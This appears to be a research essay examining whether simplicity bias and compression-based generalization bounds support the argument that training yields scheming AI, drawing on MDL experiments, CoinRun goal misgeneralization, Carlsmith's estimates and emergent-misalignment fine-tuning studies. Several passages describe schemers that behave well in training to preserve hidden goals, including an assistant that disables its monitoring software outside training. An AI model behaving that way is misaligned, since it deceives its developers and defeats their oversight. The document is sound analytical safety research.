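- A watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image, identifies the environment. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, so a network has to memorise them to use this clue.

MDL makes a definite prediction. Let L(p) be the description length of a rule p in bits, and ℓ(p) the average number of bits it takes to encode a label using that rule. The total for N images is L(p) + Nℓ(p). A longer rule q that predicts better becomes the cheaper choice when N passes

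$$N^*=\frac{L(q)-L(p)}{\ell(p)-\ell(q)}$$

In one scenario, three quarters of the images came from the same environment and there was no watermark. Colour alone then gives the right label 75% of the time, so encoding the labels with the colour rule takes 0.81 bits per label, while a perfect shape rule needs no bits for the labels. If the shape rule took 5,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, MDL would switch from colour to shape at about 6,200 images.

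In the other scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. The colour matched the labels after flipping, so a network that had memorised the 50 watermark patterns for each environment could get every label right. MDL predicts that a network will rely on shape when the training set is of intermediate size and on the watermark when it is larger.

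Marty and colleagues estimated description lengths by training networks on data in which only one clue was informative. They used the prequential subtraction, adding up the extra loss on new examples before each network converged. They did the same for partly learned versions of each rule. Their prediction at each value of N was the candidate with the shortest total description.

They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on training sets of different sizes. To find out which clue a network used, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. They also varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermark patterns, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across these variations. The networks switched to shape earlier when the colour clue was less reliable, and to the watermark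 later when there were more watermark patterns. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

More training data therefore helps at first but can later do harm. As the data grows, a network switches from relying on colour to relying on shape, which works in any environment, and then to relying on memorised watermarks, which may fail in a new one.

How quickly networks learn each of two clues alone is an impressive predictor of which one they use when both are present. But "description length" here means the number of examples a network needs to learn a clue, so the experiment does not show that networks prefer the clue with the shorter program.

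It also tests a trade-off between length and fit, whereas the argument about scheming concerns a tie, in which ℓ(p) and ℓ(q) are equal and the denominator is zero. MDL then predicts the shorter rule for any amount of data, so there is no switching point to observe. A network might follow MDL closely when one rule fits better and still break ties in some other way.

### Other explanations

Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2024 that the preference for simple functions depends on the architecture and the activation function, and is not general to neural networks. The 2025 experiments support this. Widening the starting distribution greatly weakened the preference in tanh networks but hardly changed it in networks with ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A measurement on one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

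A second explanation is that gradient descent prefers functions with a small norm, not functions with short programs. A norm measures size, and the relevant norms are large for functions that change abruptly. Gradient descent prefers small-norm functions in Wilson's linear regression example. On this account, trained networks often have short descriptions only because smooth functions tend to be easy to describe.

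The random-weights experiments can't fully separate these explanations. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that common functions also scored low on two measures of sensitivity, or how readily the output changes when the input does. The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, would be a better test. A very short program can compute it, but changing any single input changes the output. Gradient descent is known to have difficulty learning parity over many inputs, which counts against a general preference for short programs.

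Supporters of the norm explanation also point to a model consisting of a single square matrix of weights. Each matrix computes a different function, so each exact function has only one setting of the weights, and almost all settings have no pattern. Sampling weights at random would therefore give no noticeable preference for short descriptions. A defender of such a preference can reply that approximate behaviour matters more than the exact function, and that many different settings of a deep network behave alike. If so, the preference depends on how much redundancy the architecture has and which differences in behaviour count.

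### Whether Solomonoff's framework fits deep learning

Evan Hubinger and Nora Belrose disagreed about which functions training prefers in comments on a 2024 essay that Belrose co-wrote. The essay criticised the counting argument for scheming, which holds that schemers are likely because many goals lead to scheming. Similar reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit, because far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data. Yet trained networks usually generalise. Belrose concluded that neither counting argument is sound.

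Hubinger objected that the argument about overfitting fails because it misuses the mathematics, so its failure is no evidence against the argument about scheming. A suitable formalism should at least predict that networks generalise, and counting every function equally does not. Weighting functions by Kolmogorov complexity does better. He said that this weighting captures some important facts about neural networks but is badly wrong in other respects. He also granted that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

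Belrose replied that she was counting well-defined mathematical objects, namely functions on a finite set of inputs, and that she had never seen any real mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming. Her main objection was that deep learning adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. She concluded that neither the Solomonoff prior nor priors that favour fast programs or small circuits apply, and that Hubinger should rely on experimental research on how networks generalise.

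Hubinger answered that he did follow that research, and that the formalism is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, as he usually does. Belrose didn't see how this was possible and asked for an example. Hubinger also said that he had become more optimistic about settling the question with experiments than with theory.

The random-weights experiments come close to the example she asked for, since they found a strong preference for simple functions in a network of fixed size. In a later paper with Scherlis, Belrose also describes architectures as giving simple functions more volume.

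Her objection is stronger where running time matters, because the Solomonoff prior favours short programs even when they are too slow for a network with a fixed number of layers to run. Counting the bits in a schemer's goal likewise leaves out the extra computation that Hubinger agrees a schemer would need.

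## What the bounds say about behaviour outside the training distribution

Step 4 of the argument about scheming concerns situations where two goals that led to the same behaviour in training would lead to different behaviour. Compression bounds give no information about such situations, because they only limit a network's average loss on new data from the same source as its training data. Networks with exactly the same average loss on that data can behave very differently elsewhere.

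### Networks that differ only elsewhere

Let D(x) be the probability that the source produces the example x, and let ℓ(h, x) be the loss of the network h on that example. Suppose that another network, g, makes the same predictions as h on every example the source can produce, but different ones on other inputs. Those other inputs have D(x) = 0, so they contribute nothing to the population risk:

$$R(h)=\sum_{D(x)>0}D(x)\,\ell(h,x)=\sum_{D(x)>0}D(x)\,\ell(g,x)=R(g)$$

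The two risks are the same number, so any upper limit on one is also an upper limit on the other.

The computed bounds may still differ, because g may take more bits to write down. Suppose g labels digits exactly as the 3,110-bit MNIST classifier does, but uses a million patternless bits to decide how to label photographs of faces. A bound computed from g's own description would include a penalty of about 241 percentage points. But g's error rate on new digits is still at most 11.6%, the bound for the short classifier, because both networks label digits identically. A tight bound for a simple network therefore also applies to every complicated network that gives the same labels on the training distribution.

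Behaviour in situations that are merely rare in training hardly affects the bound either. If h and g disagree on only one example in a million, their error rates differ by at most one in a million, which is far smaller than the penalty in any of the compression bounds.

The guarantee extends to mild changes in the data. If a new source produces no example more than c times as often as the old one, each example's contribution to the risk grows by at most a factor of c, and so does the total risk. For the MNIST classifier, making some digits twice as common would raise the bound on its error rate from 11.6% to at most 23.2%. But if the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no value of c is large enough, and this argument gives no bound.

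A schemer and a model with the intended goal would behave alike in training, so they could be a pair like h and g. For example, an assistant might act as its developers intend in every situation that training can produce, but disable its monitoring software in a situation that training can't produce. It would have the same population risk as an assistant that never disables the software, so no bound on that risk can show which of the two the developers have. A test on held-out training data can't distinguish them either.

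### Contexts seen in training

For language models, the document-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues cover new documents from the source of the training documents. Their later token-level bounds, which rely on a martingale, cover less. The quantity they limit is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2p_h(X_i\,|\,x_{<i})\right]$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text that came before position i in the training data, and $X_i$ is a fresh draw of the next token. If a training document contains the words "She opened the door and saw a", the guarantee concerns the words that might have come next. Lotfi and colleagues say the guarantee holds for contexts seen in training, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

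They argue that the quantity is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts and a model can't predict them all by memorising the one that followed in the training data. They also estimated it for GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other language tasks.

The first point is fair, but the correlation is weak support. Larger GPT-2 models predict text better and also do better on most tasks, so almost any measure of model quality would correlate with accuracy. The computed bounds get worse as the models get larger, rising from 7.61 bits per token for the smallest released model to 8.50 for the next and 10.47 for one with 774 million weights. None of this tests the models on contexts unlike those in training.

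The restriction does little harm in some applications. For example, biologists use language models to propose changes to known antibody sequences, so the contexts they care about can be the training sequences themselves. But the restriction is a problem for predicting how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has put it in before.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a trained agent can do well on new examples from the training distribution and still pursue the wrong goal outside it. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, using reinforcement learning, which makes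 actions that lead to reward more likely. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

The agents learned to finish these levels reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

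Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right ran into it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for a company promoting its own remedy, but the paper's description of the standard agent agrees with the original study's.

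It is less clear whether the agents were completely indifferent to the coin. In the original experiment, they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

Suppose that the agent trained on 100,000 levels drawn independently from the level generator, and that its network compressed to 3,000 bits, about the size of the MNIST classifier. The square-root penalty in the compression bound would be 10.2 percentage points, so the bound would guarantee that on new levels with the coin at the end, the agent fails to reach it at most 10.2 points more often than on its training levels. A test on 50,000 fresh levels of this kind would reduce the margin to about half a point.

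Both guarantees would probably have been correct, but they would not have revealed the problem. The guarantee would have been the same for an agent that had learned to seek the coin, if its network had the same compressed size and training results.

### A few unusual levels

Langosco and colleagues also found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level.

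Based on Armstrong and colleagues' figure, an agent that always runs to the right would miss the coin in about 41% of the unusual levels. If these levels make up 2% of training, its overall failure rate is only 0.8 percentage points higher than that of an agent that seeks the coin. A bound with a 10-point penalty would be too loose to distinguish the two agents, but the difference was enough to change what training produced.

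Small amounts of such data don't always help. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal if the two goals rarely require different behaviour in training. Suppose that the total reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute in every level loses at most α in average reward. If training guarantees only an average reward within ε of the best possible, it may produce this agent when α is no larger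 than ε. The theorem does not show how likely this is, because it includes no model of the learner's inductive bias.

Their remedy is to have an adversary look for training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. They prove that an agent trained this way to within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best reward under any later mix of the same levels. This guarantee covers a changed distribution and doesn't depend on description length. It requires that developers can generate the unusual situations and reward the agent correctly in them. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods of this type reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't eliminate it.

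### When several features fit equally well

The CoinRun training levels were consistent with seeking either the coin or the end of the level, so the learner's inductive bias determined which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This resembles Hubinger's example of a network that sorts by colour instead of shape, although the maze agent's preference was not absolute.

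Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied such choices using data whose features they controlled. Each example had 50 numerical features. In one feature, high values meant one class and low values the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 had five bands of values that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. Any one feature was enough to classify every example correctly.

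The networks used only the feature that needed a single cut. Their performance fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled that feature's values across examples, but did not change when they shuffled all the banded features, even in a test with 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the banded ones perfectly from the same number of examples.

The same happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs, although a network trained only on the photographs was 95.4% accurate. Given a 0 above a truck, all four classifiers would classify the image as a car, and their performance on the training distribution would not have revealed this.

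Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies the data as well as possible. This measure can differ greatly from description length. A rule with 1,000 equally wide alternating bands needs 999 pieces, but a short program can specify it by giving the width of a band and alternating the classes. Shah and colleagues note that gradient-based training is known to fail on such patterns when there are many bands. As with the parity function, training fails to find a rule that has a short program.

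One of their experiments seems to be evidence against description length as a predictor of which features networks use. They made the single-cut feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and gave the other features seven bands each. The networks still relied on the single-cut feature and scored about 95% on new examples. By a rough estimate, the banded rule takes 50 more bits to describe because of its extra cuts but saves 0.1 bits per label, so a learner that minimised total description length would switch to it after about 500 examples. The networks were almost certainly trained on more than that, since they could learn the banded features perfectly when trained on them alone. In the coloured-digit experiments of Marty and colleagues, by contrast, networks did switch roughly when MDL predicted, but those description lengths were estimated from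 how quickly networks learn each clue.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers rely on these artificial datasets because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias had mainly been applied to simple models, and extends the study to CLIP, a large model trained on images and text.

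The preference also depends on how the network is trained. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) again used the images of digits and photographs, and trained networks in several rounds with a method based on the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. Networks from later rounds extracted much more information from the photographs. In language models, however, groups of models trained with several related methods to learn different features did no better on unfamiliar text than a group of independently trained models.

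### If the prior does the work

A defender of the argument about scheming can accept all this and reply that the bounds only reflect a bias in training towards short descriptions. On this view, that bias makes networks compress well and also determines what they do in unfamiliar situations.

The experiments support part of this reply. Something other than the data settled what the agents and classifiers did, and it did so consistently across different random starting weights and architectures. But then the evidence for step 4 has to come from studies of that preference, and the bounds themselves add nothing. The defender would have to show several things:

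- The preference operates between functions that fit the training data equally well and differ only outside the training distribution. The experiments with 128 possible inputs come close, because the networks never saw half of them. But the researchers split the inputs at random, so nothing systematically distinguished the unseen half.
- It is a preference for short descriptions, on a measure that doesn't depend on what training tends to produce. Rules with few cuts, functions with small norms and goals that bring frequent rewards are all rivals.
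- It applies to goals inside a large model, and the difference in length between the goals is big enough to matter.

CoinRun doesn't settle the second point. "Go right" sounds shorter than "go to the coin", but Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the length of either. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. In another of their games, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest required a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them even when there were far more than they needed. Langosco and colleagues suggest this may be because collecting keys gave the agents something to pursue more often than opening chests did.

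One CoinRun result also fits badly with the idea that a network stores a single, shortest goal. The agent had two parts built on a shared network, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Each part may have extrapolated from training in its own way, since neither had been beyond the wall.

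Even an ideal minimiser of description length wouldn't reliably learn the intended rule. In Marty and colleagues' analysis, such a learner relies on shape only when the training set is of intermediate size.

### Training after next-token prediction

The bounds for language models are less directly related to a model's goals, because most of them concern next-token loss on ordinary text. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, for example on human ratings of its answers, and this later training also shapes its goals. Because the later training changes the weights, the measure of success and the source of the data, a bound for the original model doesn't apply to the released one.

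The bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 apply to the weights after such training. But they limit how badly those models predict the text in the Amber collection, which is not what Meta was training them to do. A chat model could acquire a different goal in conversation with little effect on the bounds.

The bounds for reinforcement learning by Zhu and colleagues limit how often a model fails at the task it was trained on. They cover new problems from the same sources, such as mathematics questions, but a model that solved these problems in pursuit of some other goal would get the same guarantee. When a model acts over many steps, its actions also partly determine which situations it meets next, so a change in its behaviour can take it outside the distribution for which the guarantee was computed.

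## How many bits separate one goal from another

Step 5 of the argument about scheming claims that a schemer can have a goal that takes fewer bits to describe than the intended one. Both the size of this difference and how strongly training is biased toward the shorter description matter. Rough upper limits on the difference range from 50 bits to a million parameters. Nobody has measured the strength of the bias in a language model.

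### A model in three parts

When Hubinger adds up the lengths of a model's world model, optimisation procedure and goal, he assumes that the training tasks are so varied and difficult that no model can do well without understanding both the world and what its trainers want. A schemer and a model with the intended goal then differ in length only as much as their goals do:

$$L(\text{intended})-L(\text{schemer})=L(g_{\text{intended}})-L(g_{\text{schemer}})$$

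When Hubinger first presented this analysis as a talk, an audience member objected that a schemer should have a longer description, since it needs both a goal of its own and a model of the training process. He answered by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the temporary values it computes while running. A schemer can work out what its trainers want each time it runs, so its weights don't need to store the answer.

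He doesn't expect real models to divide this neatly, and he left the size of the difference open. If training favours schemers by 10 bits, he thinks a modest remedy such as combining several models might be enough, but if it favours them by 10,000 bits, developers might have to change their training methods fundamentally.

### The cost of a goal in a model that knows the world

Carlsmith tries to put an upper bound on the difference between goals by estimating how many parameters a concept takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. If the simplest scheming goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate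 conservative.

A schemer has to understand honesty to pass as honest, so it can't leave out the concept. Hubinger and others made the same point in 2023. For a model that already has a good world model W, the relevant measure of a goal g's complexity is K(g|W), the length of the shortest program for g given W.

Once a model represents a concept, the number of extra parameters it needs to aim at that concept may hardly depend on how complicated the concept is. Carlsmith's example is a person who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* probably takes more parameters to represent, but once someone has both concepts, it isn't obvious that aiming at *wabi-sabi* takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

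One can argue that some goals take more bits to specify than others by imagining the world model as a numbered list, with simple concepts near the top. Pleasure might be number 15 and *wabi-sabi* number 125,355, so a goal that points to pleasure needs 4 bits and one that points to *wabi-sabi* needs 17. Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument has this form. Many concepts could serve as a schemer's goal, so training can use whichever takes the fewest bits to point to. If the intended goal is number 12,634 and some scheming goal is among the first hundred, the scheming goal takes at least 7 fewer bits.

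Carlsmith then supposes that the list contains $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$. Labels of 50 bits would be enough to give each concept a different one. So if the encoding is reasonably efficient and the intended goal's label is about average in length, it is at most 50 bits longer than the shortest label for a scheming goal. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

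A count of $2^{50}$ concepts is generous, since it allows about a thousand for every parameter. With 500,000 concepts, roughly the number of words in an unabridged dictionary, a pointer takes 19 bits. But the intended goal may involve several concepts. Being helpful, harmless and honest might need three pointers, or up to 150 bits, plus some way of combining them. Carlsmith expects the details of this calculation to be tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

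Another difficulty for Hubinger's comparison is that a schemer must find its trainers' wishes in its world model to act on them. If its weights contain a pointer to those wishes, a model with the intended goal could use the same pointer as its goal. If the schemer instead works out the wishes while running, another model could do the same reasoning with the goal "do what training rewards", which looks about as short as "make paperclips". Hubinger disagrees, at least where the goal is reward itself. He argues that reward is hard to specify in a model's own concepts because it could mean a mathematical function, a value in some transistors or several other things.

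### Doubts about the schemer's advantage

Hubinger's subtraction works only if scheming requires nothing in the weights except a different goal. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith thinks this might take extra parameters. In a model stored at 2 bits per weight, just 25 extra weights would cancel a 50-bit advantage. Hubinger would reply that any capable model can already plan, so it can use the same machinery to plan a deception. Neither of them has measured whether scheming takes extra parameters.

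Carlsmith's second reason for doubt is that if training selected the simplest possible long-term goal, regardless of the route it took, that goal needn't have anything to do with training. For example, if "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest goal given a detailed world model, training only on gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals closer to the training task, such as acquiring gold things for ever.

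A defender could say that when a concept comes up often in training, the model needs fewer bits to use it as a goal, which would explain why a schemer might want gold rather than hydrogen. The intended goal and reward would then take fewer bits too, because they also come up constantly in training.

Strong selection for shorter goals would also weaken the schemer's motive. A schemer behaves well in training so that its goal survives. If SGD keeps replacing goals with shorter ones, the goal won't survive anyway unless it is already the shortest. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that a model might reason that training could end up favouring it, so it should make sure its loss is low. Carlsmith replies that a model would have no reason to think this if it could tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

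Carlsmith also questions whether a bias toward simplicity that helps a network predict the world would extend to its goals. If simple patterns are common in the world, a network biased toward them will predict well. But no fact makes one goal correct, so a simple goal is no more accurate than a complex one. A bias toward simple goals would be like a person's preference for a simple morality despite not believing in moral facts. Even so, he concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, though the difference may be very small.

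### Fifty bits in a generalization bound

A compression bound is far too coarse to detect a difference of this size. The 2-bit version of LLaMA2-70B takes up about $1.4\times10^{11}$ bits, and the penalty in its bound grows with the square root of that number. Adding 50 bits raises the penalty by a fraction of

$$\frac{50}{2\times1.4\times10^{11}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10}$$

or about two parts in ten billion. The penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, so the change is less than a billionth of a bit per token.

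Lotfi and colleagues report their bounds to two decimal places. A goal would have to add nearly 800 million bits, or almost 100 MB, to the model's description to raise this bound by 0.01. A million extra parameters would add only two million bits. The measurements are also too imprecise to distinguish one goal from another. Lotfi and colleagues measured the model's compressed size with gzip, a common compression program, and a different compression setting would almost certainly change the result by more than 50 bits. They also estimated the training loss from a sample of the text.

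The same is nearly true of the smallest networks. Adding 50 bits to the 3,110-bit MNIST classifier raises its penalty from 13.47 to 13.58 percentage points.

### Fifty bits as odds

If training selects hypotheses with probability proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$, the same 50 bits are decisive. A network with a description of 140,000,000,000 bits is $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely as one with a description of 140,000,000,050 bits, because the 140 billion bits they share cancel out in the ratio.

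A weaker preference gives much lower odds. With the bias exponent a from the random-weights experiments, a difference of k bits gives odds of

$$2^{ak}\text{ to }1$$

in favour of the shorter description. The table gives the odds for Carlsmith's 50 bits and for the two sizes that Hubinger mentions.

| Difference in length | a = 1 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
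| 50 bits | about $10^{15}$ to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10,000 bits | about $10^{3010}$ to 1 | about $10^{301}$ to 1 | about $10^{30}$ to 1 |

So a goal's tiny share of the network doesn't refute the simplicity argument. Whether the share matters depends on why training favours simple goals. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simple goal leaves more parameters free for other work. If so, the share matters a great deal, because freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would barely affect performance. If training instead has a built-in preference for short descriptions, only the number of bits and the value of *a* matter.

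At low values of a, other influences can easily outweigh a difference of 50 bits. Suppose some detail of training, such as the batch size, makes the longer goal a hundred times more likely. That cancels a difference of 7 bits when a is 1 and 66 bits when a is 0.1.

A low value of a also undermines Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest model of each kind. Suppose that besides the shortest scheming goal there are $2^{50}$ others, each 50 bits longer. Together, the longer goals are exactly as likely as the shortest one when a is 1, and about 35 trillion times as likely when a is 0.1. Schemers might then still be common, but because of the number of possible scheming goals rather than the shortness of any one of them. This is the counting argument, which needs a separate defence.

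### Which language measures the goal

The difference in length between two goals depends on the language used to describe them. Suppose the schemer's goal takes 1,000 bits in one language and the intended goal takes 1,050. Suppose also that this language and a second one each have an interpreter for the other that takes 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of Python. Each goal's length can then differ by up to 200 bits between the languages. In the second language, the intended goal might be up to 450 bits longer than the schemer's goal or up to 350 bits shorter.

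A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible when comparing files of several gigabytes, but not when comparing two goals that differ by 50 bits. Which goal ranks as simpler can depend entirely on whether the description language has a short word for hydrogen or for "what the user asked for".

A reasonable answer is that the choice of language isn't arbitrary, because the trained network provides it. In K(g|W), the world model is the language, and a goal is short if the network's own concepts make it easy to specify. The ranking of goals then depends on what the network has learned. Carlsmith observes that "threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen", probably because threats mattered more to their ancestors. An assistant trained on millions of requests might likewise have a very short representation of what a user wants, and nobody could work out the length of its goal from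 a list of goals written in English or Python.

### How small a change redirects a model

Experiments with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, give some idea of how little it takes to change a network's behaviour. Many of them concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave some hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

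Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose two matrices are a single column and a single row, can produce this effect. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training this adapter adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion weights. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a reckless answer and a safe one, and trained either a single rank-1 adapter or larger adapters throughout the network. They then asked the trained models eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers.

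In both set-ups, training on reckless advice quickly led to misaligned answers. Training on safe advice seemed to reverse this after only 40 examples, and the model then stayed aligned even when trained on reckless advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the reckless ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Sudden changes in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

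These results confirm that a small change can shift a model's behaviour broadly. They also suggest that part of what the adapter learned was a surface feature of the data, and learning a surface feature is weak evidence about goals.

Reinforcement learning can work with much smaller changes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's performance on school mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Their method, TinyLoRA, first factors each weight matrix into directions and strengths, $W\approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$, keeping only the strongest few. It then changes the matrix by

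$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many weight matrices share the same ones.

The paper's text gives an improvement from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, but its results table gives a smaller one, from 88.2% to 91.8%, with the starting score taken from other researchers' work. Across six sets of mathematics problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised the average to 55.2%. Training 196 numbers gave 87% of that improvement.

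Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. This fits Carlsmith's view that redirecting a capable model takes very little. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. But they tested only mathematics, and Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well.

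### Narrow and general solutions

Emergent misalignment is also a rare chance to see which of two solutions training tends to produce in a language model. A model trained on flawed code could learn to write flawed code and otherwise behave normally, or it could learn to be malicious in general. Both solutions would produce flawed code in training, and they differ only in other situations, as in step 4 of the argument about scheming.

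The general solution may well take fewer bits to describe in a model that already represents malicious characters, because the narrow one needs a condition that limits the bad behaviour to code. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report evidence that something like this matters, but only when training can't change the network much. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples of flawed code, then asked it unrelated questions. About 27 of 800 answers (3.4%) were misaligned when they used low-rank LoRA adapters, compared with two or three (0.3%) when training could adjust every weight.

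Drake and Eberstadt also compared the model's activations during misaligned and aligned answers, and found a direction associated with a malicious persona. Low-rank training moved the model's activations in this direction, while full training moved them slightly the opposite way. Adding the direction to another model with the same original training raised its rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They conclude that the persona is a shortcut to a lower loss, and that it is unnecessary when the network has enough freedom to learn the narrow task.

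Their explanation resembles MDL, in which a tight limit on description length favours the solution with the shorter description. But if training always favoured that solution, removing the limit would make no difference. The type of data also mattered. Full training on harmful medical advice did make the model misbehave broadly, in more than 20% of its answers. When the researchers steered the model away from the persona during this training, the rate roughly doubled to 50%. Their results come from one family of models, and some come from a single training run.

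Drake and Eberstadt also describe 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues that presents broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss. If so, ordinary training would favor the general solution because it fits the examples better, even without a preference for short descriptions. The argument about scheming, however, requires training to favor one goal over another that fits equally well.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trait in the area they were trained on and how often they showed it elsewhere. After a standard rescaling, the relationship between the two rates was nearly linear, and Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so it showed less of the trait elsewhere only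 because it had learned less of it.

Mukherjee and colleagues could alter the slope by changing which layers they trained. When they trained only the later layers, models learned unsafe behaviour just as strongly, but less of it spread to other areas. This restriction made the result narrower, whereas the one in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment made it broader. The number of trainable weights therefore doesn't by itself determine which solution training finds.

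### Why a small update is not a short goal

The size of an update measures how many bits were used to change a particular model, not how many it takes to describe the resulting goal. The 208 bits of the mathematics experiment are close to Carlsmith's estimate, but they only have meaning as a change to a model whose own weights take up about 15 GB. In a different model, the same 13 numbers would do something else or nothing useful.

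The size of an update also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83% on the word problems with a 13-number update, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to absorb every detail of them, relevant or not, while a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. Update size therefore doesn't measure the complexity of a skill, since it differs so much between two ways of teaching the same skill.

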